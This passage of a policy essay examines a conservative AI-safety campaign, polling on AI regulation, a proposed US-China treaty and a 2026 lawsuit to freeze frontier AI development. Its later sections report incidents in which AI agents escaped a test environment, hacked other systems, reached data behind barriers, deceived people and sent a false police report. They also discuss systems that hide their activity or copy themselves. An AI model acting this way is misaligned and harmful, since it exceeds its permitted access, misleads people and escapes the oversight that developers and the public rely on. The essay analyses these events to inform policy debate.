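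Neither the Washington Examiner nor The Dossier accuses the Alliance. Steinhauser signed the Humans First letter, but his signature is evidence that he agrees with it, not evidence of who pays his staff. He has faced similar suspicion from the industry. TechCrunch reported that he believed OpenAI had convinced itself its critics were part of a conspiracy, although the company had not subpoenaed the Alliance.

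Even a public list of the Alliance's donors might not show whether effective altruists influenced its funding. Coefficient Giving has written that right-of-center groups benefit from "identifiably right-of-center funders" and that it typically advises other donors on their policy giving. A conservative donor could have given on an effective altruist's advice, or never have spoken to one. The source of a group's money is relevant to whether politicians should treat it as the voice of ordinary conservatives, but not to whether engineers can control the systems they build.

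The Dossier also weakens the word "manufactured" by conceding that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have reached their views honestly, through years of commentary on technology and elites. It says the organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." That sounds a lot like ordinary coalition politics. Critics on the left have made the opposite accusation, calling the Center for AI Safety and similar groups a smokescreen for the largest AI companies, which the groups dispute.

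### Whether the framing persuades

Conservative voters disliked the moratorium before the Alliance had broadcast anything. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had criticized the measure, polled 763 voters with YouGov on June 18, 2025 (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*). It found that 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% favored it and the rest were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. In the institute's *Poll* from that November, 43% of Trump voters opposed adding preemption to the defense bill, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. The institute claimed in its summary that majorities opposed preemption "across parties", but among Trump voters, opponents were only a plurality. A conservative campaigner would most need to reach the Trump voters who were unsure.

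Testing AI models before release is far more popular. In the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans in May 2026, 90% of Trump voters supported it and 3% opposed it. The question presented testing as a White House proposal, which probably raised their support. But Trump and Harris voters were equally supportive on a separate question without that label. On that question, 88% of all voters wanted tests for national security and 87% wanted them for the well-being of children and families, two of Steinhauser's favorite themes.

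Voters also seem to care little about the distinction between misuse and loss of control, so blurring the two may do Steinhauser very little political harm. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the same institute, concentrating on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. They found that 70% wanted heavy penalties for a company whose AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% wanted them for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.

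Toscano and Stone also showed people quotations without naming the speakers. Of those surveyed, 44% agreed with Hawley's charge that AI works against the working man and would "install a rich and powerful elite", and 35% agreed with Sacks's call to cut red tape and help American companies win. The most people, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment. In an experiment that randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position, supporting preemption hurt Republicans in the most pro-Trump states, but the experiment did not test the arguments for that position.

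Steinhauser's appeal to distrust may be weakening. Axios (2026) reported that Republicans had become significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Concern about AI also doesn't necessarily decide votes. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people that January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the year.

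Two studies come closer to testing the messages themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction resonated mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. These results favor the June column, which warns of bioweapons and lost jobs, over the launch article. But the study only ranked messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one might persuade people who heard it alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that newcomers' views shifted after a talk at Harvard on extinction, though the 89 people surveyed had chosen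 to attend.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious compared arguments for taking AI catastrophe seriously. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to register their reaction as they listen, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script instead told the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of future dangers no longer struck them as fearmongering.

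This evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result counts against how Steinhauser opened his campaign, when he cited Altman and Amodei in print and Musk's estimate of the odds of annihilation on Fox News. The story that worked better with conservatives was also better evidence about control, because it described a system doing something its makers had not intended.

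The conservatives in these groups accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and they worried more about China than the liberals did. Some of the men feared that if America limited AI, China could keep developing it without limits. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

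## From safeguards to a treaty and a lawsuit, 2026

In 2025 the Alliance wanted safeguards on advanced AI and, according to International Business Times, was "not calling for a halt to AI innovation". By November 2026 it was asking a court to stop five companies from developing new models. Loss of control was a minor theme in Steinhauser's 2025 writing for conservatives, but in 2026 it became his main argument for a treaty with China.

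### A federal floor

In June 2026, when House members released a draft bill that would override state AI laws, the Alliance called for a federal floor, under which Congress would set minimum rules for the whole country and states could adopt stricter ones. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules whether or not Congress had written any of its own.

A federal floor would stop developers from avoiding oversight by moving to a state without any, which is one weakness of relying on the states. It would not satisfy people who want a single national standard, since companies would still have to follow whatever each state added. How much it would help prevent loss of control depends on what Congress puts in it. A requirement only to publish safety plans would not give anyone the power to shut a system down. The mandatory testing and government approval that Steinhauser had endorsed in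 the May letter to Trump would do more.

Much of the Alliance's other work that year concerned dangers other than loss of control. Some of it addressed economic harm, and by June its website JobLoss.ai had counted more than 125,000 jobs lost to AI. Steinhauser also wrote about military AI in *Will Investing In AI Cost Us Our Humanity?*, an opinion piece for the conservative Daily Wire that responded to an executive order to put advanced AI "into the hands of America's warfighters". He stressed the order's promise of "responsible use", a caveat that he said the industry's allies in government often ignore. He appealed to human dignity as well as national defense. The dignity argument only partly overlaps with concern about loss of control, because dignity is a reason to have a person decide whom a weapon kills even if the weapon obeys perfectly.

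### The treaty and Cruz's objection

American state and federal laws don't bind laboratories in China, so Steinhauser urged a treaty before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, a Washington Examiner column, makes this case. It appeals to Trump as the author of a book on dealmaking and asks him to end the "reckless competition" that is raising the chances of "human beings losing control of AI". Blaming the race itself is closer to the effective altruists' explanation than to Steinhauser's 2025 complaints about greedy and censorious companies.

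His former partner Mark Beall had already proposed something similar. Beall (2025) testified to the House in June 2025 that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and to hold narrow talks with it on superintelligence that might produce a deal if each side could verify what the other was doing.

Steinhauser told The Verge that he had asked Senator Ted Cruz about an agreement to "race commercially" while staying out of a race to superintelligence. Cruz, he said, did not believe America could make such a deal with its adversary, and thought China would develop the technology anyway if America didn't. Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* quotes Cruz's reply to Elon Musk in the podcast that the Alliance excerpted for its first advertisements. After Musk put the odds of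 a machine takeover within ten years at 10% to 20%, Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese."

Steinhauser told the same reporter that both countries would be "in the same boat" if either built something catastrophic. He was explaining Cruz's thinking at the time and may have meant this as part of Cruz's view, but it works better as a reply to Cruz. An American would reasonably prefer that Washington gave the robots their orders if the danger is misuse, but their country of origin hardly matters if nobody can control them. The foreign bioweapons and cyberattacks in Steinhauser's June 2025 column therefore mostly support Cruz's side, and Steinhauser's argument for a treaty depends on the risk of losing control.

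Cruz and Steinhauser may also disagree less than it seems about what America stands to win. Cruz told Townhall's readers in June 2026 that the winner would get "trillions and trillions of dollars of investment and millions of jobs". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he adds that the winning nation's values will shape the technology. A country could win most of that with AI it controls. Steinhauser's bargain would let the commercial race continue and rule out only the last step, but it may not be possible to tell where that step begins.

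Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, the middle of Musk's range, that a treaty would cut this to 5%, and that Chinese dominance through secret cheating would be half as bad as the catastrophe. The treaty is then the better choice as long as the chance of China cheating its way to dominance is below 20%. Racing could also end in Chinese dominance, which would strengthen the case for the treaty. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would side with Cruz. But Cruz seemed to accept Musk's odds when he made his joke, so he needs to be very confident that a treaty would fail.

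### What a treaty would have to verify

Inspectors can't measure superintelligence directly, so negotiators would probably limit what goes into it, such as the number of advanced chips used to train one system. Large data centers are fairly hard to hide because they draw enormous power and use chips that only a few factories can make. But an inspector could count every chip without learning what the chips were computing. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so a limit that was safe when both countries signed it could become too loose within a few years. And unlike a missile, a finished model is a set of files that someone can copy and move.

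Testing the models themselves would help, but sharing the details of the tests could be risky. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises both countries not to explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialized knowledge in fields such as biology. If an American team showed the Chinese every test to prove a model was safe, it might also teach them how to attack the model. Inspectors would need a way to confirm a result without seeing all the details of the tests.

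Partly for such reasons, some specialists want much less than a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of anything like arms control. They would keep American export controls out of the talks. China would probably still raise them in any negotiation over chips, and the Alliance supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An exchange of practices could make each country's developers more careful, but it would not stop them from racing.

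A conservative might also ask who would carry out the inspections. Tribune News Service quotes Peter Thiel, the investor and early Cruz backer, warning that AI regulation could give governments power of a "global totalitarian character". Steinhauser fears a police state himself, so he would find this warning hard to dismiss. A treaty enforced by national inspectors with narrow powers would be easier to defend to his audience than a world agency.

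Both sides can claim Reagan's "peace through strength". He built up American forces for years, then in 1987 signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. That history suits Steinhauser quite well, because Reagan used strength to get verified restraint from an enemy he did not trust. But Reagan could build more missiles without making them harder to control. If more capable AI is harder to control, building it to gain leverage increases the danger that the treaty is supposed to prevent. So the slogan supports speed in defending networks and in military systems that people can reliably control, and restraint on systems that might escape control. However, both kinds of system run on the same chips and often on the same underlying models.

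### What the two governments agreed

The September summit produced little of what Steinhauser wanted. Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported that Trump meant to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". The two sides agreed to keep talking and to discuss a way to notify each other about incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described as a safety channel.

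Such a channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network on their own, Beijing might mistake it for a US government attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the call would come after people had lost track of the agents. CBS News also reported that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Using one term for everything makes it harder to write a treaty that permits ordinary AI and forbids superintelligence.

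In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement is about leaders choosing to hand decisions to AI, whereas the column had asked for an end to the race that could take that choice away from them.

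These events are awkward for Cruz's argument but don't refute it. China was publicly asking for safeguards, and the American president refused. Xi gave up nothing by asking, and China, which is behind, has an obvious interest in slowing the United States. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) had noted before the summit that each country saw the other as the problem. Nobody has yet tested whether China would accept inspections.

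### AI agents in real systems

The strongest new evidence about control came from incidents at American companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the Alliance and two other nonprofits joined, begins with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, the incident that had horrified many people in Engagious's dial tests. The plaintiffs say that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI did not discover the escape until days later. Other agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

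One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia report, a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Claude got past a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data. The plaintiffs say reports then emerged that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. No court has tested this account, though the plaintiffs cite news reports for the Philadelphia and Georgia cases.

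The incidents are good evidence that a capable model can do serious things its developer did not intend, and that the barriers around it can fail. They are weaker evidence that models resist correction, because an agent can break into a database without resisting its developer's attempts to switch it off. The OpenAI incident comes closer to loss of control because nobody knew the agents needed correcting for several days. The plaintiffs use "loss of control" for such events whenever models act without human intervention, which is a looser definition than being unable to stop them. A system that hid its activity or copied itself elsewhere would meet the stricter definition, and judging by the delay at OpenAI, it might have several days before anyone noticed.

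The incidents are also relevant to Cruz's preference for American killer robots. The agents came from American companies, and America's lead over China did not protect several American targets, including the University of New Mexico.

### Doubts that anyone can build superintelligence

Some critics think the dispute concerns a machine that will never exist. Roger McNamee, for example, argues that statistics applied to stored data can't produce an existential risk. Steinhauser acknowledged to The Verge that most people don't believe a "digital God" is possible, but said they worry about what developers are trying to build.

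Cruz made a similar argument at a Senate hearing, where he dismissed warnings of future danger as the work of "wealthy and well-connected AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies". That is hard to reconcile with his other objection. If superintelligence is a fantasy, China can't win a race to it, and America would lose at most some diplomatic effort and bargaining power by promising not to build it. Cruz could answer that he only wants to win the race in ordinary AI, but Steinhauser's bargain would allow that.

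The agents of 2026 did not need to be superintelligent to get out of OpenAI's test environment, so doubts about superintelligence are not a reason to relax about control. The companies do expect AI to go far beyond people. Google DeepMind has called AGI plausible by 2030. ThreatBeat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* reports that Anthropic warned that AI able to build itself "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", although it was "not inevitable". These are only forecasts, and they come from companies that sell AI.

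### The lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the Alliance, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). The four plaintiffs share the complaint, so its wording, such as "Defendants must be stopped", is not necessarily Steinhauser's.

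The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which a judge can order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. Private groups can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves, which is presumably why the plaintiffs also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

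Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves, known as recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

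The last item describes loss of control in almost those words, and self-improvement could lead to it. The catastrophic risks include bioweapons, which are mainly a misuse risk. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, so the plaintiffs' publicity mixes misuse with loss of control, much as Steinhauser's columns did.

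The plaintiffs have a much easier case about past harm than about future harm. Breaking into computers is already illegal, and they can point to real victims. Developing superintelligence breaks no obvious law, so they must persuade a judge that the work is a nuisance, and they quote the defendants to support this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, but he includes biological attacks, so this is not an estimate of loss of control. Anthropic made a more useful admission in its November filing for investors, where it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but they also face legal penalties for misleading investors.

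Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That condition is close to Steinhauser's position when the Alliance launched, and under it a company would know what it must do to resume work. But nobody yet knows how to prove alignment, so in practice the condition might amount to a freeze.

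A conservative might dislike the Alliance's suit for letting one San Francisco judge set policy for the whole country. Cruz would have the stronger objection that Chinese developers are not defendants. An American freeze without a treaty would leave them free to catch up and give Beijing less reason to sign one. A temporary order that depended on progress in treaty talks would make Steinhauser's two proposals more compatible.

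A court order against all five defendants would let the American companies stop together without having to agree to do so. OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but a company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. Companies that slow down together run a legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development.
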